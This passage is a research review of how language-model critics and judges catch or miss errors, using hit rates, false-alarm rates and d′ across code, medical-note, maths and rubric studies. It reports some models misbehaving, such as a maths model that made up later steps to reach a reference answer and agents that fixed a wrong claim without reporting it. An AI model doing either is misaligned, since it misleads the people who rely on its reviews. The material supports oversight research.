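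OpenAI met the same trade-off when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, and that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. To control this trade-off, their system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it comments on. Raising the bonus works like lowering the threshold, because the longer critiques it produces cover more real problems but also include more spurious ones.

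Training had a different effect. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on bugs that people had found in real answers than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time on ordinary data. Changing the threshold can't normally raise both, so this is good evidence of higher sensitivity. People working with CriticGPT also did better than the model could alone at any setting of the bonus, mainly because they deleted some of its spurious comments.

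McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating of flawless answers that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was therefore finding real faults that people had overlooked, although some of the difference could be due to persuasive critiques. Most of its objections didn't lead to a much lower rating.

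More recent models are not all reluctant to object. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models rejected large shares of the correct programs. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The fullest prompt named no kind of error. It asked the model to answer the same yes-or-no question first and then, if the answer was no, to explain why and repair the program.

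The table shows the results on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The values of d′ and c follow from Jin and Chen's error rates.

| Model | Prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 93.4% | 58.5% | 1.29 | −0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain and fix | 94.6% | 62.3% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 89.7% | 34.7% | 1.66 | −0.44 |
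| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Explain and fix | 92.3% | 39.6% | 1.69 | −0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Yes or no | 94.8% | 60.9% | 1.34 | −0.95 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Explain and fix | 95.7% | 74.3% | 1.06 | −1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes or no | 96.4% | 74.7% | 1.14 | −1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explain and fix | 98.1% | 88.2% | 0.89 | −1.63 |

All four models caught more bugs with the longer prompt because they objected more often. Sensitivity stayed level for Claude and Gemini and fell for the two smaller models. A test on buggy programs alone would have made the longer prompt look like an improvement.

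GPT-4o reacted most strongly. When asked for an explanation as well as a verdict, it went from accepting 19 buggy MBPP programs to accepting none, but it also rejected nearly 200 more correct programs, about ten for each additional bug it caught. In almost half of all the false alarms that came with an explanation, the model claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, it held the program to a requirement that wasn't in the task. But on another set of tasks, asking for an explanation alone slightly reduced both of Gemini's error rates. Yang and colleagues' monitors, like GPT-4o, raised more false alarms when the prompt required evidence.

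Other recent results show some critics accepting wrong answers and others rejecting correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) asked models to check database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of the correct queries defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The reluctance that Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 is therefore not a fixed property of strong models, and an operator has to measure how readily a critic objects for each model, task and prompt.

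### False assurances and false hints

A critic that simply follows what it is told should miss errors when told that the work is sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with restaurant recommendations. A request listed several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met them all or failed exactly one. The critic also saw customer reviews, including the one that revealed the failure. Five models judged 19 such tasks repeatedly.

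Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had reached them. A short account listed four general steps. A detailed one went through the criteria one by one and marked each as met. The most detailed also included a claim that the assistant had rechecked one particular criterion and confirmed it was met. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the criterion it failed, so the claim was false.

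The accounts didn't mislead the critics, who caught 98.6% of the wrong recommendations with no account and all of them with the two longest accounts. Across the whole experiment, 98% of their correct objections named the criterion that had been broken. But the critics also objected more often to sound work when given an account. The false alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 50% with the short one and 60% with the detailed one. Adding the explicit assurance that the broken criterion had been checked left the rate at 60%.

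The effect varied widely between models. Between no account and the most elaborate one, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the false alarms occurred because the reviews didn't name the restaurants, and critics complained that they couldn't tell which place a review described. Adding the names removed this complaint and cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%, still far above its 25% rate with named reviews and no account. Its stated confidence didn't help identify false alarms, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

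Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold but did not change sensitivity, with d′ going from 2.42 to 2.68. These values are weaker evidence than they look because the critic missed no errors. That makes H 100% and z(H) infinite, so the researchers applied a standard correction to keep z(H) finite, and the reported d′ depends largely on the number of items. False alarms clearly rose, but the errors were too obvious to test whether a false assurance can make a critic miss a subtle one.

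Unlike a false assurance, a false hint indicates that an error is present but describes the wrong one. *SemVerBench* (2026) comes close to the right comparison, although its models answer questions about compatible software versions rather than criticise work. On 61 hard questions, each model received a true hint ("I think the answer is..."), a false one in the same tentative style, an uninformative one, or none. A true hint raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet from 67% to 97%. False hints typically changed at most two answers, and accuracy with them was often at least as high as with no hint.

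*SemVerBench* suggests that getting a hint prompted the weakest models to check more carefully, whatever the hint said. The same could happen with a critic. A prompt that names a calculation error might lead it to reread every step and find a unit error instead, in which case the rereading would explain the improvement, rather than the content of the hint.

The tone of a false hint probably matters as well. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models repairing faulty programs received an instruction that confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. The instruction had to refer to a real loop, variable or condition, and its writers were told not to hedge. The paper calls the models' response "blind obedience". But all the programs were faulty and the task was to repair them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a hint would make a critic find fault with correct code.

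### What a hint experiment has to include

None of these experiments gives a critic both true and false hints about the error type and tests it on both flawed and sound work. An experiment that did this would need the following conditions, using the hint "This solution contains a unit conversion error" as an example.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No hint, flawed and sound solutions | The starting hit rate and false alarm rate |
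| The hint on solutions with a unit error | The hit rate with a true hint |
| The hint on solutions with some other error | The hit rate with a false hint |
| The hint on sound solutions | The false alarm rate with the hint |
| The hint with no solution attached | How far the hint gives away the answer by itself |

Sound solutions must come with the same hints as flawed ones. If only flawed solutions have hints, a critic can score 100% by objecting whenever it sees a hint, without reading the solution. The hint-only baseline in the last row tests for this. A hint can also reveal where the error is. For example, if only one step converts units, the hint "unit conversion error" identifies that step before the critic has checked anything.

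False hints, which name a type of error the solution doesn't contain, separate the effect of naming the right error from the effect of naming any error. Suppose the critic from the worked example, with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, is given a hint naming one type of error. Its hit rate rises to 70% on solutions with some other error, and its false alarm rate rises to 22% on sound solutions. Its d′ is still about 1.3, so the false hint has only made it object more. Its hit rate rises to 80% on solutions with the named error, for a d′ of about 1.6. Of the 30 percentage points gained in hit rate, 20 would come from readiness to object and 10 from knowing the type of error.

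The experiment should also separately count the objections that identify the actual error, as Chen and colleagues did, because a false hint may lead a critic to reject a flawed solution for a fault that solution doesn't have.

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves have the same width. If they don't, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Researchers can avoid relying on this assumption by adding a condition in which the prompt names no error and only tells the critic to object whenever it has any doubt. If that prompt catches as many errors as the hint with no more false alarms, the hint has not improved the critic's judgement.

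Such an experiment needs many solutions. With 50 flawed and 50 sound solutions, the numbers Li and colleagues used for each error type, the standard error of d′ for the critic without a hint is about 0.3. If each condition used different solutions, even the rise from 1.28 to 2.12 in the worked example would be slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference. Using the same solutions in every condition would help, but detecting a small improvement for a single error type would probably still require several hundred solutions.

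## Why a critic misses an error its prompt does not name

When a hint improves a critic's judgement, the improvement doesn't show why the critic missed the error without it. Suppose a critic whose prompt doesn't mention units passes the tank solution, in which 30 minutes became 30 hours. There are several possible explanations, each pointing to a different remedy. The critic may have checked the division but not the units. It may have detected the mismatch but left it out of the verdict. It may be unable to work out the right answer. Because the error is a missing conversion, there may have been no text for the critic to react to. Or it may have accepted "30 hours" because the solution presented it as the answer.

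Critics miss some kinds of errors more often than others. *Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 20 short machine learning programs, each with one common methodological mistake. The prompt was the same for every program and asked for a list of the issues in the code without naming any kind of mistake. Three open models reviewed each program 25 times, and GPT-4, used through the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, reviewed each one five times. Many of the mistakes concern test data, the examples a programmer sets aside to check how well a trained model does on new cases.

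| Mistake in the program | DeepSeek Coder | GPT-4 | Mean of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by accuracy alone when one class is rare | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| No separate test data | 88% | 100% | 80% |
| Comparing models without tuning them | 72% | 0% | 59% |
| Rescaling the data before setting test data aside | 12% | 100% | 31% |
| Filling in missing values before setting test data aside | 12% | 0% | 3% |
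| Selecting features before setting test data aside | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| No comparison with a simple baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three mistakes that come "before setting test data aside" are the same fault, since each leaks information about the test data into training. GPT-4 found the fault every time when the early step was rescaling, but never when it was filling in values or selecting features. It could evidently recognize such a leak but didn't do so in all three cases. Each mistake appeared in only one program, so some of these differences may come from the programs themselves. Kumar and colleagues also didn't count false alarms, so a model that listed many complaints had more chances to score.

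### Too many things to check

A piece of work can be wrong in many ways, and a critic checks for only some of them before giving a verdict. One explanation for the errors it misses is that the prompt determines which checks it makes, and without guidance it makes the usual ones. If so, more thinking or several separate passes should turn up more errors that the prompt doesn't name, even without new information about the work.

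The open models in the programming study fit this prediction. DeepSeek Coder found 37% of the mistakes in an average pass, but over 25 passes it found 17 of the 20 at least once, so it could find many mistakes that it usually missed. In 2 of the 25 passes, for example, it noticed that records from the same patient could end up in both the training data and the test data. Repetition did not help GPT-4, which found each mistake in either all five passes or none, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that Copilot's settings made its answers nearly identical. Running a critic 25 times also produces 25 lists of reported mistakes that someone has to sort through.

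*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a second look more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors of different types. The same model then reviewed them, either in the session that produced them or in a fresh session containing only the finished work. In the fresh session it found 48% of the factual errors, 37% of the contradictions, 19% of the omissions, 19% of the passages that a reader could misunderstand, and 13% of the "contextual" errors, things that wouldn't work in their intended environment.

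The prompt for these fresh reviews named all five types, so the low rates show how little it helps a critic to name a type of error in broad terms. To check a date, a critic has one thing to look up, but to answer "Would this work correctly in its intended environment?" it has to imagine the environment and everything that could go wrong there.

A second review in the same session, with the first one visible, caught 22.7% of the errors, against 28.3% for a single review, and its precision was also lower, at 21.0% against 26.2%. Repeating a review is evidently not enough if the critic looks for errors in the same way, though the first review may have influenced the second. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because Song excluded one of the three single-review runs when its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. A program also matched the findings to the planted errors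 by location and keywords, even though some reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, varied the amount of thinking while keeping the prompt fixed. Their judges compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation it describes. Most of the flawed notes omit one fact from the transcript. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

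Giving a plain judge room to reason raised its result from 57% to 67%. A judge told to list the transcript's facts and then check each one gained about as much, from 55% to 67%. But a judge given a carefully hand-written prompt with eight worked examples gained almost nothing, from 63.5% to 64.9%.

Breaking up the task helped more than extended reasoning did. One system first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then gave a separate verdict, present or absent, on each fact. It reached 79% without extended reasoning. When Fox and colleagues put a similar list into the plain judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, it reached only 63%. By their estimate, the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. A critic can apparently skip checks even when its prompt lists the things to check.

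A modified form of the search explanation therefore has good support. Critics seem to repeat the same familiar checks, and extra effort helps mainly when something directs it to different ones. However, the strongest results come from notes with missing facts, and missing facts may be hard to detect for a separate reason.

### Noticing a fault without reporting it

A critic might also detect an error but not report it because nothing in its instructions implies that the error matters. If so, researchers should be able to recover that information another way, without telling the critic anything more about the work.

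One way is to look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word or part of a word as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was wrong, and compared them with asking the model whether its answer was true. The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each figure is the chance that the method rates a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

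| Method | Trivia | Pronoun questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question, before the answer | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the key words of the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On mathematics, the model's own assessment was no better than guessing, while the probe on its answer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones very well. Orgad and colleagues also report cases in which the correct answer could be identified from a model's activations even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

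The middle row weakens the case that the model notices errors it doesn't report. Before the model had written any answer, a probe predicted errors better than the model's later assessment did. It can't have been detecting a fault in the answer, so it must reflect something about the question, such as how hard it is for this model. Only the further improvement in prediction in the bottom row could come from the answer itself.

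Probes also need training on answers that someone has already labelled right or wrong, and they didn't carry over to tasks that need different skills. So a probe, too, depends on someone having met the relevant kind of error before. These models were also assessing their own answers, which is not quite the same as a critic assessing another's work.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an agent whose reasoning contains a wrong claim often works out the right answer without stating that the claim was wrong. This doesn't matter if the agent only has to finish a task, but a critic that did the same would seem to its user to have missed the error.

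One of the judges Fox and colleagues tested was already in commercial use, and its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered the share of flawed notes the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. The share should have risen if the judge had been detecting omissions but not reporting them because of the line. Replacing the line with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts.

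The judge could therefore detect some omissions that it didn't report until told to. The instruction may have led the judge to treat omissions as errors or to start looking for them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even with the instruction, the judge passed about three quarters of the flawed notes.

Naming a type of error in a critic's prompt can also just make the critic more likely to object. Fox and colleagues changed a judge's prompt to include a check for omissions and tested it on 300 medical texts whose only errors were wrong statements. The hit rate rose from 88% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 53% to 73%, but the judge's ability to tell flawed texts from sound ones did not change. The prompt named a type of error that none of the texts contained, so it was close to the false hint that earlier experiments lacked.

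### Not knowing the right answer

A critic that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell that someone else's solution is wrong. If this is why it misses errors, naming the error type should help little, because the name doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and providing a reference answer should help a lot. The critic's failures should also cluster on questions it gets wrong itself.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested the last two predictions with 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human annotators marked each answer right or wrong. Every judge also answered the questions itself, which showed which ones it could answer correctly. In the comparison below, the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The figures are Cohen's kappa for agreement with the annotators, where 0 means chance agreement.

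| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Both judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, and a correct reference removed most of the difference. When a judge used its own wrong answer as the reference, it agreed with the annotators even less often. With human references, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-4o did without them. The gap between questions a judge could and couldn't answer was narrower for the smaller judges. Qwen, for example, did about equally badly on both kinds of question when it compared pairs without a reference.

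Lack of knowledge can't explain every missed error, though. In Li and colleagues' experiment, even GPT-4 found the wrong step more often when it was told the error's true type. A type name doesn't contain the answer, so the failures it prevented must have had another cause.

A critic can miss an error even when it has the right answer. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, with and without a full reference solution. The reference raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54% to 64% on grade-school problems from GSM8K, and from 39% to 44% on more advanced problems. Llama 3.1 405B solves about 97% of GSM8K problems, but even with the reference it found the error in only 62% of the students' solutions.

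Whether a model had solved the problem itself barely predicted whether it found the wrong step. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving maths problems, even got worse when given the reference solution, dropping from 45% to 30% on the grade-school set. When asked to correct a student's work, it often left the first mistake in place and made up later steps to reach the reference solution's final answer.

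These results are compatible with those of Krumdick and colleagues because the tasks differ. A judge can decide that an answer is wrong by comparing the student's final result with the reference's. To locate the error, it has to match the student's steps to the reference's, and the two solutions may take different routes. When Srivatsa and colleagues had the models first rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's method, GPT-4o located 49% of the errors in the advanced problems and Llama 3.1 405B located 48%, up from 40% with the ordinary reference. Missing knowledge thus explains many wrong verdicts, but much less of the difficulty in locating errors.

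*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of the errors in its own output, while Claude, a stronger model, detected only 10%. But each model was checking its own errors, and the paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" ones. The errors left in a strong model's work may be exactly those that its knowledge doesn't cover, so the result supports this section's explanation about as much as it counts against it.

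### Nothing on the page to react to

When a step is missing, the critic has no text to quote and test, as it would with a wrong statement. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) links this to how language models process text. In attention, each position in a text draws on other positions according to how well their "keys" match its "query". A deleted line has no position, so it has no key to match. If this explanation is right, models should find added material much more easily than missing material, and marking the gaps should help.

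Fu and colleagues gave 14 models two versions of a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, with about a tenth of the lines deleted from the second version, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking, had an F1 of 71%. Thinking raised F1 by about 8 points for Gemini and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the reasoning was often several times as long as the document.

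For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from the *Harry Potter* books into the poems instead of deleting lines. All three models they tested found the inserted lines with an F1 of around 99.5%. The same models scored 74%, 30% and 33% on finding lines deleted from poems. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a line of *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem by its style alone.

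Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The attention account predicts this gain, but the markers also reveal where every error is, which would help a critic that had too much to search. The result therefore doesn't show that attention is the cause.

None of these scores is for a current model. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website still listed results for the original 14 models. But newer work finds the same gap between added and missing material. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which ranked a note with an added or altered fact below its sound version in 79% to 94% of cases. For a note with a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap. When another part of the note restated the missing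 fact, even the best of the eight designs scored 53%, which is close to guessing.

Fox and colleagues' judges also had a harder task than the models in AbsenceBench, because a clinical note paraphrases a conversation and legitimately leaves much of it out. Human reviewers may not share the weakness. In an experiment Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors in draft messages to patients.

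The same asymmetry appears when models review answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted wrong entries in some keys and removed correct entries from others. Models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. After a correction for false alarms on sound keys, the detection rate was 30% for wrong entries and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% could be due to chance.

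Yet critics do notice some omissions, apparently when they expect something to be there. In the programming study, they noticed missing test data 80% of the time and the use of only one performance measure 89% of the time, but they noticed missing safeguards against overfitting only 27% of the time and never noticed the missing baseline. All four faults are omissions, so absence alone doesn't explain why critics miss some of them. In Song's reviews, omissions were easier to find than contextual errors, even though contextual errors are visible in the text.

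To find an omission, a critic must first work out what the work should contain, which takes a larger search than checking the sentences already there. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. For sets defined by a simple rule, extended reasoning reduced this gap in GPT-5.1 from 0.26 to 0.01 on the F1 scale. Listing a set is a different task from detecting an omission, but if a fixed limit of attention caused the gap, longer reasoning probably would not have nearly closed it.

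### Taking the work as given

The last explanation is that the critic accepts the text without question because of where it comes from. If so, the critic should catch the same error more easily when the text is labeled as coming from a different source, even though the words and the critic's knowledge are the same.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. If the model corrects the error in one place but not the other, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning the models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in a user's message.

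*The Self-Correction Illusion* reports a similar result for agents. Agents openly rejected a wrong claim more often when it was moved, word for word, from their private reasoning into a message from an outside source. Telling them to distrust themselves, while leaving the claim where it was, did not have this effect. The paper's explanation is that models have learned to respond to other people's statements but have not learned to dispute phrases in their own reasoning. The agents often reached the right answer anyway, so part of the effect comes from agents noticing the error but not reporting it.

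For critics in ordinary use, the effect is probably smaller. A critic usually receives the work as somebody else's, which is the favourable condition in these experiments. In Song's comparison, reviewing in a fresh session had no reliable advantage over a single review in the original session, with F1 scores of 28.6% and 27.1%. The fresh session was clearly better only when compared with a second review in the original session. In the restaurant experiment of *Beyond Accuracy*, accounts supporting a recommendation made critics object more.

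A critic may be lenient toward work by the same model even when it isn't told who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and that human-written reference answers narrowed the difference. That suggests shared gaps in knowledge as much as trust, because a judge that makes a mistake when answering will tend to make it again when marking. Trust also doesn't easily explain why critics question some types of error much more often than others. A critic that trusted the work should overlook a wrong date as readily as code that won't run on its users' computers.

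### Telling the explanations apart

A critic can miss different errors for different reasons, and more than one reason can apply to the same error. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to collect errors that a critic missed under a general prompt and present each one again in several ways: with more passes, with a direct question about the faulty passage, with a reference answer, with a marker where something is missing, and with another author's name. None of these studies tests all of these conditions on the same errors.

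| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too many things to check | More passes or separate checks find more, with no new information about the error | Good. Separate verdicts helped greatly in the notes of Fox and colleagues. Extra thinking helped some prompts, and a repeated review in Song's experiment didn't help. |
| Noticed but not reported | Probes or a different question bring out the fault | Suggestive. The probes of Orgad and colleagues beat the models' own assessments, but partly by predicting which questions are hard. |
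| Right answer not known | A reference answer helps much more than the error type | Good for verdicts, as Krumdick and colleagues found. Weak for locating errors, where Srivatsa and colleagues found that models often failed even with the solution. |
| Nothing on the page | Critics find added material more easily than missing material | Strong for the difference itself. The attention mechanism proposed by Fu and colleagues remains unproven, and critics do notice some expected items that are missing. |
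| Work taken as given | The same error is easier to catch under another author's name | Good for models checking their own output, as in *Self-Correction Bench*. Weak for critics that review other people's work. |

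## What a list of named errors does to the errors left off it

An operator who learns that a critic misses certain errors can name them in its prompt. This often helps the critic find those errors, but it could make the critic worse at finding others. Suppose the prompt for the tank problem asks for calculation errors and misread numbers. The critic checks that 240 / 8 is 30 and that both numbers match the question, then accepts "30 hours". A plain request to find mistakes might have led it to question the unit.

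A list of named errors could make a critic less likely to report an unlisted error, such as a wrong unit. The critic might check only for the listed errors and never check the unit. It might also detect the wrong unit but have nowhere to record it, if the output consists of one verdict for each listed error. To test for either effect, researchers have to compare how many unlisted errors the same critic reports with and without the list.

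### Hints from a COBOL checker

IBM uses language model judges to review programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many business systems still depend on. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) first studied what these judges missed. A language model wrote 100 programs with deliberate faults, human experts confirmed the faults, and the team compared them with two judges' reviews. The faults that the judges repeatedly missed fell into six categories and included writing to a file without checking that it is open and calling another program without checking that the call succeeded. The team then wrote a rule-based checker that recognises more than 30 types of issue by matching patterns in the code.

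For the test, the same model wrote 100 new programs, each with several subtle errors. Four judges reviewed each program with their usual prompt, and again with the checker's findings about that program added. One version of the longer prompt just appended the findings, and another told the judge to address them in detail. The judges covered 45–53% of the issues without the findings and 63–94% with them. The best result came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

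The checker's findings are true hints, since they describe faults in the program under review. Unlike most true hints, they are available in everyday use, because the checker produces them automatically. But a judge can repeat a finding such as "no status check after the call" without looking at the code, so repeating it doesn't show that the judge detected the error.

The way Fandina and colleagues calculated coverage adds to the problem. They didn't know the true number of errors in each program, so they used the number of distinct issues that the checker or the unhinted judge reported. Suppose the checker reports six issues in a program and the unhinted judge reports five, with one in common. The total is ten, and the unhinted judge scores 50%. A hinted judge that copied the checker's six messages and found nothing itself would score 60%. Combining the two lists, with no hinted judge,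 would score 100%.

By this measure, even the best hinted judge did worse than the two lists combined. The measure also leaves out every error that both the checker and the unhinted judge missed, and it counts the unhinted judge's false alarms as errors. The rise to 94% shows that judges can adopt another tool's findings, but it doesn't show that they got better at finding errors. Fandina and colleagues report that the explanations also became richer.

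Fandina and colleagues also checked whether hints made judges miss issues they had otherwise found. They turned each unhinted review into a list of issues and had gpt-oss-120b search for the same issues in the hinted review. The hinted judges reproduced only about 45–70% of the issues they had found without hints, with DeepSeek-v3 at 70% and gpt-oss-120b at 67%. Fandina and colleagues conclude that the hints drew the judges' focus away from issues the hints didn't cover.

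That conclusion needs a second run of the unhinted judge for comparison, which the paper doesn't report. If a judge finds each of many issues half the time, a second run with the same prompt will reproduce only about half of its first list. Judges do vary this much, as DeepSeek Coder's repeated passes in the study by Kumar and colleagues showed. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four code changes that had the same effect on the program, but the judge scored three of them 0.76 and the other 0.24. Some of the missing 30–55% in the COBOL study could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and some could be issues that gpt-oss-120b failed to recognise because they were worded differently.

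The two claims are also hard to reconcile. The unhinted judges' own findings make up at least 45% of the total. If gpt-oss-120b lost a third of them, its coverage couldn't exceed about 85%, even if it repeated all the checker's findings. The reported figure is 94.4%. Fandina and colleagues also state that detection of the issues only the unhinted judge had found "remained stable or improved slightly". Averaging over programs might explain part of the discrepancy, but it seems more likely that the second analysis used a stricter matching standard, in which case the loss was smaller than it looks. The study gives reason to suspect that hints crowd out other findings, but doesn't establish it.

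### Naming the dimension to grade

An older benchmark, FBI, avoids the problem of an unknown total because its researchers planted the faults. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) starts with GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 requests and alters them in 22 ways, such as replacing a name, reversing a fact or using the wrong unit. Students vetted the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain a fault and 516 contain only a harmless change, such as a paraphrase.

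GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. With the plain prompt, it gave each answer a score and an explanation. Another prompt named the dimension to grade, which was hallucination for factual questions. The table shows how often an alteration made no difference to the judge. In pairwise comparison, where the judge is given both answers, this means that it did not rate the original above a faulty answer, or that it rated the original and a harmless paraphrase equally.

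| Prompt | Factual fault made no difference | Harmless change made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain | 54% | 71% |
| Single answer, dimension named | 74% | 96% |
| Single answer, dimension and rubric | 76% | 97% |
| Pairwise, plain | 46% | 74% |
| Pairwise, dimension named | 44% | 71% |
| Pairwise, dimension and rules | 42% | 72% |

In single-answer scoring, naming the dimension apparently made the judge much worse at penalising factual faults. But the list covered most of these faults, since a check for hallucination should catch a changed name or date. Only removed facts clearly fall outside the list, and they account for 69 of the 483 factual answers, too few to explain a rise of 20 points.

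The harmless changes point to another explanation. With the dimension named, the judge almost stopped reacting to them as well. If any change of score counts as an objection, its hit rate on factual faults fell from 46% to 26% and its false alarm rate fell from 29% to 4%. Its d′, a measure of sensitivity, therefore rose from about 0.5 to 1.1. The calculation is rough because the harmless changes come from all kinds of task, not only factual questions, but it suggests that naming the dimension raised the judge's threshold for lowering a score without reducing its sensitivity.

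A coarser scale could have raised the threshold in this way. The prompts with a rubric used scores from 1 to 3, but the paper doesn't give the scale for the plain prompt or for the one that only named the dimension. If the plain prompt used a ten-point scale, the judge could take off one point for a wrong date. On a three-point scale, the smallest deduction is a third of the marks, which may be too large for the judge to apply to such an error. Detection improved slightly when Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the rubric's scale to 1–5.

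In pairwise comparison, which needs no scale, naming the dimension made almost no difference for factual faults and reduced misses by 8 to 13 percentage points in long-form writing, instruction following and reasoning. But *Judge Anything* (2025), which tests judges on images and other media as well as text, reports the reverse pattern. Checklists brought scores closer to human ones but either did not improve pairwise comparison or made it worse.

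Some of the judges' explanations in FBI mentioned a fault that did not lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues took cases in which the faulty answer had scored as well as the original, and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the judge's explanation reported any mistake. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only a little, so in most of the misses the explanation did not mention a mistake either. Still, an operator who keeps only the scores will miss some faults that the explanations mention.

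### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can miss errors even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical answer with a dose a hundred times too high. No criterion covers the dose, so the dangerous answer scores the same as the safe one.

To find out how common this is, they took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model inserted one error of 13 possible types into each answer, without reference to the rubric. Each answer was then scored with and without the error, using the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

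On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. If ties count as half, the original answer won 60% of the time on HealthBench and close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, where guessing would give 50% on either. The HealthBench Professional rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench, so they cover fewer of the facts an error could change. The original won most of its comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these errors matter.

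The grading model received each criterion in a separate request. When it is judging only whether an answer recommends a follow-up visit, the dose should not affect its grade. The ties mostly show that the rubric had no question to which the error was relevant, so they don't show that a list distracted the grader.

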